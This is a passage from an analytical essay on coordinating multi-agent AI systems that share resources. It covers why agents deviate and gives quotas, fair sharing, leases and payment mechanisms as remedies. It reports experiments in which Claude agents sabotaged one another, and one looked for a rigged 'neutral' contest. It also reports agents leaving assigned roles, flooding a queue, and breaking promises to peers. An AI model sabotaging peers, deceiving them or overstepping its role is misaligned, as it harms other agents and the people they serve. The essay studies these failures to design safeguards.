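All three prompts left the server's rule unchanged, so an agent still got more by asking for more. This is consistent with private gain causing the overuse, but the experiment doesn't include the check that would confirm it, which is to have the server cut only the part of a request above 4. An agent would then gain nothing by asking for 8, and any remaining overuse would need another explanation.

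Another of their experiments does change a payoff. Three agents, A, B and C, queued for one processor, with too few cheap hours for all of them to finish. An agent that had just completed a stage of its job could move one other agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, A and C tended to promote each other, and both finished while B did not. When it cost $80, A and C cooperated only briefly. A finished both stages of its job, C finished only one, and B got a turn. There were only six trials, and no agent broke a plan, since the rules allowed the move. Still, the fee changed what the agents did, and a designer testing for private gain would look for that kind of change.

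In a third experiment, some agents actually left their assigned roles. In a simulated warehouse, a picker brought items from the shelves and a faster packer shipped them. Each completed operation earned 10 points, and each idle second lost 0.1. In nine of ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the packer started picking items itself. With GPT-4o-mini it never did, and in one case it waited until its score reached −18.8, equivalent to 188 idle seconds.

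Huang and colleagues suggest that the packer might have kept to its role without the idling penalty, but they did not test this by removing the penalty. Gemini may instead not have known that picking was off limits, because the agents' instructions included role names but no rule about keeping to those roles. To test both explanations, a designer would need two more sets of runs, one without the penalty and one with the rule stated outright.

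### When the agent misunderstands or mishandles the protocol

The best-known case of agents mishandling a protocol is Cursor's coding agents, which held locks too long or wrote to a shared file without them. Lin adds in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agents tried to lock and unlock the file when the rules did not allow it, and generally did not understand what holding a lock meant. The twenty agents spent most of their time waiting for locks, and their throughput fell to that of one to three agents. Cursor gave them a tool for waiting on another agent's work, but they rarely used it.

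Restating the rule through more prompting did not help, so Cursor tried a simpler rule. In the version that Lin described in January, agents could read the file freely, but the system rejected an agent's write if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This reduced the overhead but did not end the confusion, and the agents still chose small, safe tasks over difficult ones.

According to Lin, separating the planning role from the worker role solved many of the problems. In the final design, each worker has its own copy of the code, does one task and hands back the result without contacting other workers, so it has almost no protocol to misunderstand. Leases would have been a smaller change that fixed the abandoned locks, but they would not have prevented writes made without a lock.

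This is Cursor's own report. The company revised its prompts and design as it went along and did not compare the old and new versions on the same tasks, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. The failure of prompting also doesn't prove that the agents misunderstood. The report mentions no penalty for an agent that kept a lock, and Cursor did not test whether one would have changed the agent's behavior.

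*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* tests more carefully whether agents break contracts because the terms are too hard to meet. The paper raised the chance that an agent could satisfy the terms from 55% to 95% and added clauses for unexpected events, but the language models remained consistently non-compliant. This largely rules out difficulty as the explanation, although an agent can also misread an easy contract.

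A designer should run this kind of check inside the full system. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ambiguous requests, such as a trip to a city that shares its name with other places. Working alone, the model asked what the user meant. As the first agent in a chain that passed work to others, it never asked, in four scenarios run three times each. An agent that shows it understands a rule when tested alone may still guess when other agents are waiting for its output.

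The agents preserved the shared energy reserve when renewal kept up with demand and drained it when renewal did not. Misunderstanding is only one possible explanation for why they drained it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measure the damage by the reserve gap, which is the reserve's average shortfall below its most productive level, as a fraction of that level. In the scarcest condition, the gap ranged from 0.39 to 0.58 across the three model families, and the reserve was effectively empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs.

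The prompt was the same whether renewal was abundant or scarce, so the agents were not simply inclined to drain any reserve they could reach. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that limited planning, partial understanding of how the reserve renews, and failure to coordinate could each produce this result, and that they cannot tell from their experiment which was responsible.

A rerun of the scarce condition with the models set to reason for longer gives a partial check on planning and understanding. Gemini's gap fell from 0.46 to 0.10. GPT's went from 0.39 to 0.46 and Grok's stayed at 0.58, and neither change was statistically significant. Too little reasoning was probably part of the problem for Gemini. For GPT and Grok, a designer would have to try something else, such as giving the agents a quota or a way to talk to one another.

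### When the agent's instructions conflict with the plan

An agent can also deviate because it is following its owner's instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report by the company that makes the Claude models, describes such an experiment. Three copies of one Claude model had orders to convert a shared program from Python to another language, but each had a different target language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

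Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage their work and protect its own. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent shut the others out by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or nothing was settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were never settled.

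The 98% figure overstates how peaceable Mythos 5 was, because in some of those episodes an agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents reached a truce by holding a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their original instructions. This ended the harm to the other agents but left two of the three instructions unfulfilled. In its reasoning, one agent looked for a contest that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

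Anyone who had compared the three instructions before the agents started would have found this conflict. In practice, the instructions may come from three people who never see one another's orders, so someone has to collect them. Penalizing sabotage would be reasonable, but each agent would still have a task it could finish only by undoing another's work.

Conflicts can also appear later, if the plan changes but an agent's instructions aren't updated. Huang and colleagues set up a chain of three trading agents whose main goal was to protect the user's money. The user's first message also contained a directive or belief that later news contradicted, such as an order never to sell. The agents changed course early in only one of twelve runs, and in some of the others they changed course only after heavy losses. A designer who revises a timetable or quota should therefore check that no agent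 still has the old one in its instructions.

### When all the agents reason alike

Agents that run the same model on similar information often make the same choice. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same moment gave their code branch the same name. In another, agents that could talk to one another played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. This is the closest of Anthropic's examples to a group leaving a shared plan together, but the company gives no figures for it.

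It does give figures for a job queue in which several agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

Anthropic presents the flooded queue as a failure of conformity, but private gain could also have caused it. An agent that asks more often than its neighbours presumably gets more jobs through, and agents with nothing in common would discover that too. Testing a group of agents that run on different models would help separate the two explanations. If that group floods the queue just as badly, the designer should look at the payoff for asking more often. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, and adds that its success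 would depend on the agents' prompts, their motivations and the underlying model.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested whether more capable models share a limited resource better. In each round, every agent chose whether to request one unit. If requests stayed within capacity, agents that requested a unit scored 1 and those that didn't lost 1. If requests exceeded capacity, the scores reversed. The agents knew the capacity and the group's size but could not communicate.

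With four agents and a capacity of two, large models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and small models in 53.8%. Four agents that each decided by a fair coin toss would overload it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to agents with similar reasoning and the same history making their requests at the same time. They caution that the comparison between large and small models is not fully controlled, since the 43 runs differed in several ways at once.

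Their results for three agents sharing one unit suggest a simpler explanation for at least some of the overload, which is that each agent made requests too often. Agents with a prompt describing them as optimists overloaded the system in 89% of rounds, compared with 25% for cautious agents. Yet the optimists' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round, and three independent agents that each made a request 79% of the time would also overload the system in about 89% of rounds. A designer should therefore check both how often each agent makes a request and whether their requests coincide.

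Mixing models may not solve the problem. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes seven agents, built on six small language models, competing for between one and six units. When there were units for fewer than about half the agents, groups of different models that also adapted to their results overloaded the system more often than a random benchmark. When there were units for more than about 60% of the agents, the same groups had almost no overloads. In the most elaborate version, where agents also formed factions, a single unit was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, compared with about 26% under the benchmark's formula.

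Each agent in Johnson's benchmark makes a request with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. This rule uses the capacity, which the language-model agents never saw. Johnson calls the benchmark a population of identical models and recommends cheap, identical software when a resource is scarce, but the result supports randomising requests at the right rate more than it supports using identical language models. In Johnson's calculations, identical agents that adapted to their results did worst of all under scarcity. Mixing models may therefore still be better than using identical agents that learn, but it won't make up for a severe shortage.

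### Overuse and broken agreements

None of the agents in the energy, computing or capacity experiments had agreed to quotas or to taking turns. The experiments show that greater capability doesn't reliably prevent general overuse, but they don't show how often one agent would break a plan that the others were keeping. An agent that takes too much when nobody has set a limit might or might not respect a limit if given one.

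*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) shows that a model that contributes little to a group may still rarely deceive the other agents. Models in the study decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to a group. With no manager and no communication, Claude cooperated 100% of the time, Grok 16% and Qwen never. Grok's deception rate was only 0.9%, while Qwen broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises, or about 19. A designer who looked only at contributions would have put Grok and Qwen in the same category and missed this difference in honesty.

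Adding a plan to the overuse experiments could turn them into tests of a single defector. In Mori and Johnson's game with four agents and two units, the agents could avoid overloads by taking turns in pairs. Suppose one of the two waiting agents makes a request anyway. The system overloads, and both agents whose turn it was go from scoring 1 to losing 1. The other waiting agent goes from losing 1 to scoring 1, so the external cost is 2. The agent that broke the rota loses 1 either way, so its private gain is zero. The payoffs therefore give it no reason either to break the rota or to follow it. If it broke the rota often, the designer could set aside private gain as an explanation and start with the wording of the rule. Tests that deliberately plant a defector in a group measure how much harm it does after it deviates, rather than why an agent would deviate.

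The cause of a defection matters because a remedy for one cause may not work for another. For example, charging an agent for holding a lock won't make it release the lock if it doesn't realise it is holding one.

| Cause | Remedy that can work | Remedy likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains by deviating | A charge, a penalty or a limit it cannot exceed | Explaining the rule again |
| It misunderstands or mishandles the protocol | A clearer or simpler rule, or software that handles the protocol for it | A charge |
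| Its instructions conflict with the plan | New instructions from whoever has authority over both | A penalty that leaves the conflict in place |
| All the agents reason alike | Assigned turns, randomised requests or, if capacity is ample, a mix of models | Excluding one agent |

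## Setting limits that a deviating agent cannot exceed

A limit that the shared resource itself enforces can work regardless of why an agent deviates, because the agent doesn't have to understand the limit or have a reason to respect it. Cursor's task file had a lock, but agents could write to the file without it, so the lock protected the file only while every agent used it correctly. If the system had refused writes from agents without the lock, confused agents would still have wasted time, but they could not have changed the file out of turn.

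### Quotas and token buckets

The simplest enforced limit is a quota for each agent, which the resource checks before it grants a request. In a renewable pool, the quota should depend on the stock. In the earlier example, five agents each took 10 units a month from a pool of 100, and a single excess of 5 units eventually emptied it, so the other four agents lost 304 units over the year. If the quota is instead a tenth of the current stock and the same excess still gets through, the stock falls to 90 and stays there, because the agents take 45 units a month and the remaining 45 double. The other four agents each lose 1 unit a month, or 44 units in total over the rest of the year. A slightly smaller fraction would let the pool recover.

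A quota on requests has to allow for uneven work, usually with a token bucket. Each agent has a bucket that holds up to *B* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second. Each request uses one token, and the system refuses or delays requests when the bucket is empty. An agent can therefore get at most *B* + *rt* requests through in any *t* seconds. The agents in Anthropic's job queue asked for a place 30 times a second. With a bucket of 5 tokens and a refill of one a second, such an agent would get at most 65 of its 1,800 requests through in a minute. The check has to come before the scarce part of the system. Bandwidth was scarce in that queue, so a server that received all 1,800 requests and then refused most of them would have saved little.

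Token buckets limit each agent separately, so ten agents with five tokens each can still send 50 requests at once. A server that handles ten requests a second needs five seconds to clear them. Agents that run on the same model are especially likely to send requests at the same time, so the designer also needs a rule for dividing the resource when permitted requests exceed its capacity.

### Sharing a resource when requests exceed capacity

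Ten agents share a capacity of 100 units and are due 10 each. Nine ask for 10, but one asks for 60, which brings the total to 150.

| Sharing rule | Agent that asks for 60 | Each of the other nine | External cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to requests | 40 | 6.7 | 30 |
| Max-min fair | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Proportional sharing cuts every request by a third, so the deviator gains 30 units and the other nine agents lose 30 between them. Max-min fair sharing raises every agent's allocation at the same rate until the agent has what it requested or the capacity runs out. Here the capacity runs out when all ten agents have 10 units, so the deviator gains nothing from its larger request and the others lose nothing. The same rule would have removed both the private gain and the external cost when one agent requested 8 teraflops in the server experiment by Huang and colleagues.

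Unlike a fixed quota, max-min sharing doesn't waste spare capacity. If one of the nine asks for only 4 units, the other eight still get 10 each and the deviator gets 16. The rule guarantees each agent its planned share, but a deviator can still take spare units that another agent needs. If one of those eight really needs 16 units, it and the deviator get 13 each, even if the deviator has no use for its units.

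Fair queueing applies the same idea to requests that arrive over time. The server keeps a separate line for each agent and takes one request from each in turn. Suppose ten agents are due to send one request each to a server that handles ten a second, and the first agent sends 100. If the server takes requests in order of arrival, the 99 extra ones delay each of the other nine agents by 9.9 seconds, a total of 89.1 request-seconds. If it takes them from each line in turn, the other agents aren't delayed, because the extra requests wait in the first agent's line.

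The server should measure each agent's use by service time, since an agent could otherwise gain by bundling a hundred small jobs into one large one. It must also be able to interrupt a job, or one very long job will hold up every line.

### Leases and fencing numbers

Suppose 20 agents share a file, and the agent that holds the lock never releases it. If the lock has no expiry, the other 19 agents wait indefinitely and lose 19 agent-minutes every minute, or 9,120 over an eight-hour night. A five-minute lease limits their loss to 95 agent-minutes, which they reach only if all 19 are waiting from the moment the lease begins.

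That figure assumes that the holder has crashed or lost track of the lock. An agent can also keep the lock by renewing its lease, so the system has to limit renewals too. With three renewals allowed, the longest hold is 20 minutes and the worst loss is 380 agent-minutes. The next lease should then go to a waiting agent.

Expiry creates a new problem if the old holder is still running. Suppose agent A takes a five-minute lease on the file, then stalls for six minutes waiting for its language model to reply. The lease expires, and agent B takes over. When A resumes, it overwrites B's work. Having A check the clock before it writes doesn't solve this, because A can stall between the check and the write. The lock service can't prevent the overwrite either, because A writes directly to the file.

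Fencing numbers keep an agent whose lease has expired from changing a file after the next leaseholder has read it. The lock service numbers leases in order, and every agent must send its lease number with each read or write. The storage system records the highest number it has received and rejects any request with a lower one. If agent A held lease 33 and agent B now holds lease 34, A's late write fails once B has read the file. If only writes carried numbers, A could still change the file after B had read it but before B had written to it, leaving B with an outdated copy.

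Fencing works only if the resource can check the fencing number. An outside payment service that ignores these numbers will accept a late payment from agent A. Fencing also can't remove a robot that is already standing in a doorway, so if that robot's reservation expires, the next robot is sent towards an obstacle.

Smaller locks also reduce the harm. At Cursor, one lock covered the file that every agent needed. In Carlini's experiment, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, each lock covered only one task. The 16 agents claimed tasks by writing text files to a shared folder, and if two claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. Agents had to remove their own locks, and Carlini describes no expiry, so an agent that stopped working would have left its task undone, but the other 15 would have continued with other tasks.

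### Separate copies and machines

An agent with its own copy of a resource can't block the others while it works. Carlini gave each agent a separate container (an isolated environment with its own files) and a separate copy of the code. Cursor's final design also gives each worker its own copy. The agents still have to combine their work at the end, and Carlini reports frequent merge conflicts, which the agents could usually resolve.

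Separate copies helped much less when all the agents had the same job. Once Carlini's agents began compiling the Linux kernel, each hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel with an established compiler and only a random selection of files with the compiler the agents had written, so different agents found different bugs.

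Agents with separate copies may still share a machine. When Cursor limited the memory its agents could use, the disk became the bottleneck, because hundreds of agents were compiling at once and reading and writing many gigabytes a second. Lin adds that common programming tools have their own shared locks. A designer who caps one resource should therefore measure the others again. Giving every agent its own machine would remove this contention, but the designer would pay for a lot of duplicate storage and idle capacity.

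### Slack built into the timetable

Robots have to share junctions, so protection against delays has to be built into their timetable. A plan is *k*-robust if the robots avoid collisions even when each of them loses up to *k* time steps and then continues along its route. The others don't have to wait or change course, so the external cost of any such delay is zero. According to *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding*, the guarantee holds however many robots are late, as long as none is more than *k* steps late.

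In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding and Executing*, Atzmon, Stern and colleagues (2020) prove that a plan is *k*-robust exactly when no two robots are due at the same place within *k* steps of each other. In their example, one robot is due at a junction at time 1 and another at time 3. If the first robot is delayed by one step, it passes through at time 2 and the junction is free by time 3. If it is delayed by two steps, both robots are there at time 3. The plan is therefore 1-robust but not 2-robust.

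The cost of the best plan never falls as *k*, the number of delays a plan must survive, rises, since every plan that survives two delays also survives one. The increase can be small where robots have room to go around one another. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Atzmon, Stern and colleagues (2018) planned routes for ten robots on an open 8-by-8 grid and averaged the results over random problems.

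| Delays each robot can have | Total steps in the plan | Planning time, fastest method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 41 ms |
| 1 | 51 | 78 ms |
| 2 | 53 | 875 ms |

Protecting against two delays per robot added about 8% to the total number of steps but made planning about 21 times slower. On a much larger map from a video game, the robust plan often took no more steps than an ordinary one. *Introducing Delays in Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2023) criticises robust planning as requiring a lot of computation and being overly conservative. These results support the first criticism more than the second, although the second would hold at a narrow doorway. To allow for a three-turn stop there, five robots would have to cross four turns apart, and the last would cross in turn 17 instead of turn 5.

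A *k*-robust plan also doesn't make a robot move again after *k* steps, so something else has to enforce that limit, such as a control system that keeps each robot close to its timetable. *Robust Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery with Delays* (2023) notes that robots still have to replan after more than *k* consecutive delays. When *k* is large, the planner may also fail to find a safe enough route, and the robot then has to try again at the next step.

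### What limits cost the agents that comply

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures how much resource caps affect agents that are just doing their work. Anthropic ran the same Claude model under different caps on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark with recommended memory and processor allocations for each task. In the strictest setting, the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the loosest setting had no cap.

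Under strict enforcement of the recommended allocation, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. The failure rate fell to 2.1% when the cap was three times the recommended allocation and to 0.5% with no cap. The share of tasks the model completed was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement.

About two-thirds of that gain, almost 4 points, came from loosening the cap beyond three times the recommended allocation. Below that level, success rates varied no more than chance would explain, because most of the tasks killed by the strict cap would have failed anyway. Above it, the model could install large software packages and run memory-intensive tests, so it solved tasks that it otherwise couldn't.

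Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed allocation and a higher ceiling at which the system kills the container. It suggests choosing them so that the model scores about the same at both levels, which for this benchmark allows a ceiling of three times the allocation. That advice suits a test meant to compare models fairly. In a working system, the designer has to weigh the extra tasks that a higher ceiling would let the model solve against the harm one container could do to others, and Anthropic didn't measure that harm.

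Limits on the quality of work can also hold up other agents' work. Cursor at one point required fully correct code before every commit (a saved set of changes). Lin reports that a single typo could then halt the whole system. Workers abandoned their own tasks to fix the error, and many got in one another's way. Cursor dropped the requirement and accepted a small, steady rate of errors, which Lin suggests cleaning up before release. The system then peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, but Lin gives no figure for the stricter version, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

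Carlini made the opposite change. Near the end of his project, new features often broke working code, so he added automatic tests and stricter enforcement to block commits that did this. This may have seemed worthwhile because he had 16 agents, while Cursor had hundreds, and a check that every agent must pass holds up more agents in a larger system. Cursor also removed an agent that reviewed and merged all the workers' changes, because it had become a bottleneck.

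### Choosing a cap from the spread of demand

A designer can choose a cap by recording how much of a resource agents use when they follow the plan. Any cap in place during these runs must be loose, because a tight one would hide how much the most demanding jobs need. Suppose that of 1,000 jobs on a shared machine, half need at most 6 GB of memory, 95% need at most 12 GB, 99% need at most 18 GB, and the largest needs 40 GB.

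The right memory cap depends on how much harm is done by killing honest jobs and by letting defectors take too much memory. In this invented case, killing an honest job wastes 30 agent-minutes. One job in 200 belongs to a defector, which takes as much memory as the cap allows, and the other agents lose 20 agent-minutes for every gigabyte it takes above 6.

| Cap | Cost of killing honest jobs, per job | External cost of defection, per job | Total |
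|---|---|---|---|
| 6 GB | 15.0 | 0 | 15.0 |
| 12 GB | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 18 GB | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 40 GB | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The best of these caps is 18 GB, three times what the typical job uses. If only one job in 2,000 belonged to a defector, the 40 GB cap would be slightly better, with a total cost of 0.34 instead of 0.42. A cap at the typical level of use is by far the worst in both cases, even though it prevents all excess use. In a dense setting, harm usually rises faster than excess use, which favours a tighter cap than this calculation suggests.

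The caps can add up to more than the machine has, as long as the agents' peaks rarely coincide. If ten agents with caps of 18 GB share 120 GB and peak independently, they will seldom run out. But if they all run on the same model and start the same heavy step together, they run out whenever each needs more than 12 GB, which happens in 5% of jobs. Staggering their start times might be better than lowering the cap. Caps also ignore how urgent each job is, which a price that rises with scarcity could take into account.

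### When the agents belong to different organisations

In the cases discussed so far, one designer could set limits for every agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at the Gradient Institute consider who can set limits when no single organisation controls the whole system. They wrote this framework for the Australian government, which released it in August 2026. They distinguish systems run by one organisation, systems where several organisations accept shared rules, and open environments with no central authority.

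Within one organisation, Reid and colleagues suggest platform-wide ceilings on resource use, the rate of calls to outside services, and the number of helper agents that agents can start. They also suggest limiting how long each agent can run, in effect a lease on the agent itself, so that a helper shuts down even if the agent that started it has already stopped.

One paper discusses the overuse of shared resources mainly as a problem between organisations, but its example involves only one. The organisation's agents share a daily pool of credits for an outside service. Each agent spends freely because doing so helps its own task, and the credits run out long before the pool resets. All the agents then stall, including those that used very little. The organisation could divide the credits among its agents, but when several organisations share a pool, none of them can impose a quota on the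 others.

Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails in that case, because an organisation whose agents hold back loses out to organisations whose agents don't. The limits therefore have to be part of the shared framework. The organisations can agree to cap their own agents, and the shared infrastructure can enforce quotas, rationing or prices. It can also have circuit breakers, which slow or pause all use when total use passes a threshold.

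Under the framework, participants shouldn't know what triggers a circuit breaker, in case their agents learn to exploit it. But then agents trying to comply can't tell how close they are to the threshold. Enforced quotas for each agent can be published, since knowing the quota doesn't help an agent exceed it. It therefore seems better to rely on published quotas first and keep the circuit breaker for cases where the total is too high even though every agent is within its quota.

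Reid and colleagues present these controls as options and don't claim to have tested them. They argue for shared enforcement mainly on the basis of the incentives involved, simulations such as GovSim, and earlier research on how people manage common resources.

### Where limits fail

Limits don't work if agents can reach the resource without going through whatever enforces them. In an open environment, an organisation can cap its own agents' actions and spending, although Reid and colleagues warn that choosing the thresholds is difficult. The cap protects others from those agents, but it doesn't protect the organisation from anyone else's agents.

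Limits for each agent also fail if one agent can pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Suppose the agent that wanted 60 units in the earlier example registers five extra identities and asks for 10 units under each of its six names. The system now receives 15 requests for 10 units each, and max-min fair sharing grants each about 6.7. The deviator collects 40 units and the other nine agents lose 30 in total, as under proportional sharing.

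Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. A quota for each agent would have given some of these people far more than others. The figures don't prove that anyone was running a Sybil attack, since a person may have honest reasons to run many agents.

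The remedy is to set quotas per owner and link every agent to an owner with a verified identity. An organisation can do this for its own agents, and a group with shared rules can require it of its members. In an open environment, no authority can make every agent carry an identity. Commercial platforms can issue identities to the agents they host, but agents that people run on their own machines have no comparable issuer.

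## Charging agents for the costs they impose

A cap stops an agent from exceeding its share even when the agent has a good reason to. Suppose a robot carrying medicine would gain 50 by staying in a doorway for one more turn, and the robots behind it would lose a total of 4. A cap that forces it out leaves the group 46 worse off. A charge lets the robot decide whether to stay, but deducts the 4 from its gain if it does.

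Write *g* for the agent's private gain from a deviation and *e* for the external cost, and set the charge equal to *e*:

the agent deviates only if *g* − *e* > 0, that is, if *g* > *e*

the group's total payoff then changes by *g* − *e*, which is positive

The charge doesn't appear in the group's total because it only moves money from the agent to whoever collects it. To set it, the designer has to know how much the defection harms others, but not what the agent gains or why it defected. An agent that waits in order to make a broken schedule workable again isn't charged, since its external cost is negative.

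Economists usually propose charging per unit of activity. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a paper on automation, defines a Pigouvian tax as a charge per unit equal to the marginal external cost, which is the harm done by one more unit. A lower charge leaves part of the harm unpriced, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. A charge that is right for a tiny deviation can also be too low for a larger one. On the busy server in the earlier example, a charge based on the slope of the delay curve would recover only half the harm from one extra request a second.

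Even a rough charge is much better than none. In *The AI Layoff Trap*'s model, the group's loss rises with the square of the uncharged harm, so charging for half the harm would remove three-quarters of the loss.

### Paying for a place in a queue

Agents A, B and C each need one turn on a machine that serves one agent per turn. Waiting costs A 5 per turn, B 3 and C 1. The order with the lowest total cost is A, B, C, in which A doesn't wait, B loses 3 and C loses 2. But only the agents know these costs, and if places in the queue were free, each would exaggerate its cost to move forward.

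In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, every agent reports its cost. The mechanism then chooses the order with the lowest total reported cost and charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others.

| Agent | Others' waiting cost with the agent present | Others' waiting cost without it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 4 |
| B | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
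| C | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 |

Honest reporting is best for each agent whatever the others report. If B reports honestly, it loses 4 in total, 3 from waiting and 1 in payment. If B claims a waiting cost of 6 per turn, it goes first, but A and C together lose 7 instead of the 1 they would lose without B, so B pays the difference of 6. If B claims 0.5, it goes last and pays nothing, but it loses 6 by waiting two turns.

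### Charging for an overrun

These payments are calculated on the assumption that each agent leaves after one turn. If A stays for a second turn, B and C each wait one turn longer and lose another 4 between them, but A still pays only the 4 it was charged for going first. If the extra turn is worth 2 to A, A will stay and the group will be 2 worse off. A payment fixed in advance can make agents report honestly without giving them any reason to keep to the plan.

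The designer therefore has to charge agents for what they do as well as what they report. Here the charge would be 4 for the extra turn, and A would stay only if it gained more than that. The same charge would apply if A had broken down, which gives its owner a reason to maintain it. This assumes that the system detects every overrun, whereas a fine has to allow for the ones it misses.

Some earlier mechanisms do make payments depend on what happens during execution. *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (2013) describes one that pays agents afterwards, according to which tasks they completed. It assumes that agents always attempt their tasks, so it handles failure but not defection. *On Scheduling Mechanisms Beyond the Worst Case* (2022) describes work in which the mechanism checks machines' declared costs while the machines run, and a machine that overstated its costs incurs the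 overstated amount.

An overrun charge based on the reports from B and C creates a new reason to lie. If B reports a waiting cost of 4.9 instead of 3, its place and its own payment stay the same, but A's charge for an extra turn rises from 4 to 5.9. If the turn is worth 5 to A, A now leaves, although the group would have gained 1 if A had stayed. B saves a turn of waiting and pays nothing. Its only risk is that it might overshoot A's report, which it doesn't know, and then it would go first and pay 6. Basing the overrun charge on records of what past delays cost would remove this incentive.

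### Payments in multi-agent path finding

VCG payments become hard to compute when agents need whole routes instead of places in a queue. *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for agents with separate owners, such as delivery drones. Each agent reports the value of reaching its destination and the cost of each time step. Its welfare is that value minus the cost of its route, and the mechanism looks for collision-free routes with high total welfare.

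The three mechanisms differ in how many plans they consider:

- **PCBS** (payment conflict-based search) finds the best plan. It starts with the shortest route for each agent and resolves collisions one by one, exploring what happens if either agent gives way. To find an agent's payment, it repeats the search without that agent, so 100 agents require 101 searches. In the worst case, the time for a search grows exponentially with the number of agents.
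- **EPBS** (exhaustive priority-based search) resolves a collision by giving one agent priority over the other. It explores both choices until no branch contains a collision, and picks the branch with the highest reported welfare. The number of branches can also grow exponentially.
- **MCPP** (Monte Carlo prioritised planning) draws a set number of random priority orders. For each order, it plans one agent at a time, and each agent avoids the routes of those before it. It then picks the best of these plans. The work grows in proportion to the number of agents and the number of orders.

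EPBS and MCPP compute payments from the plans they have already found, without searching again. For each agent, they identify which of these plans is best for everyone else. The agent pays the others' welfare in that plan minus their welfare in the chosen plan.

In all three mechanisms, an agent's payoff after payment is

its own welfare + the others' reported welfare − an amount that its report cannot change

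The mechanism picks the plan with the highest total reported welfare. If an agent reports honestly, that plan also gives it the highest payoff. The argument works for EPBS and MCPP only because no agent can change the list of plans by changing its report. Standard fast planners don't meet this condition, because reported costs steer their search, so an agent could lie to influence which plans they evaluate.

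EPBS and MCPP may miss the best plan. They can also charge an agent less than the external cost it imposes, because every plan they compare includes that agent's route. Suppose MCPP handled the three-agent queue and drew only the orders A, B, C and A, C, B. It would choose A, B, C. Neither order is better for B and C together, so A would pay nothing, although its presence costs them 4. A would still have no reason to lie.

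Friedrich and colleagues tested the mechanisms on four maps with up to 3,000 agents and a time limit of 60 or 90 minutes. PCBS achieved the highest welfare but could not solve the larger problems in time, and EPBS scaled about as badly. MCPP with 100 orders handled much larger groups. In three-dimensional versions of two of the maps, it solved every problem within an hour, including those with thousands of agents. It also achieved higher welfare than the baseline, a single random priority order with no payments. The size of this gain is a poor guide to what any particular system would gain, because the researchers could increase it at will by making the agents' values and costs more varied. On a spacious three-dimensional map, even PCBS barely beat the baseline.

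With 1,810 agents on a 32-by-32 grid, nearly all MCPP payments were zero or very small. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to the agents causing few externalities, but the payment rule could also explain it. An agent pays only if one of the other 99 plans would have been better for everyone else, and leaving one agent out of 1,810 rarely changes which plan is best. Payments could therefore be close to zero even on a badly congested grid. None of the three mechanisms charges an agent that leaves its assigned route.

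A plan with the highest total welfare can leave some agents much worse off than others. Anand, Ali and Banerjee (2026), in *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, raise this objection to Friedrich and colleagues and consider only plans that pass three fairness tests. One limits the difference in welfare between any two agents, another favours the worst-off agents, and the last rejects a plan if switching to another would bring larger proportional gains than losses. Their mechanism chooses the plan with the highest reported welfare among those that pass. Each agent pays a critical rate for every step of its route. This rate is the reported cost per step above which the agent is sure to get that route.

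Anand and colleagues state that honest reporting is always best under this mechanism, but they print no proof. The claim may be wrong, because the fairness tests use the reported costs. Suppose reaching the destination is worth 10 to each of two robots, and their welfare must differ by less than 3. One robot has a five-step route at a true cost of 1 per step, so its welfare is 5. The other's is 7, so the plan passes. If the first robot reports a cost of 1.5 per step, its welfare appears to be 2.5 and the plan fails. The robot's report has changed the list of plans, which EPBS and MCPP don't let a robot do. The experiments measure search time, which was at most about 3 seconds for the faster of two methods. They don't test the payments or whether a robot can gain by lying.

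### Shadow prices

A coordinator can also charge for capacity without asking agents about their costs. It broadcasts a price, and each agent plans as if it paid that price for each unit it uses. The coordinator raises the price when total demand exceeds capacity and lowers it when capacity is left over. The price at which demand just fits capacity is called the shadow price, and it equals what one more unit of capacity would be worth to the group.

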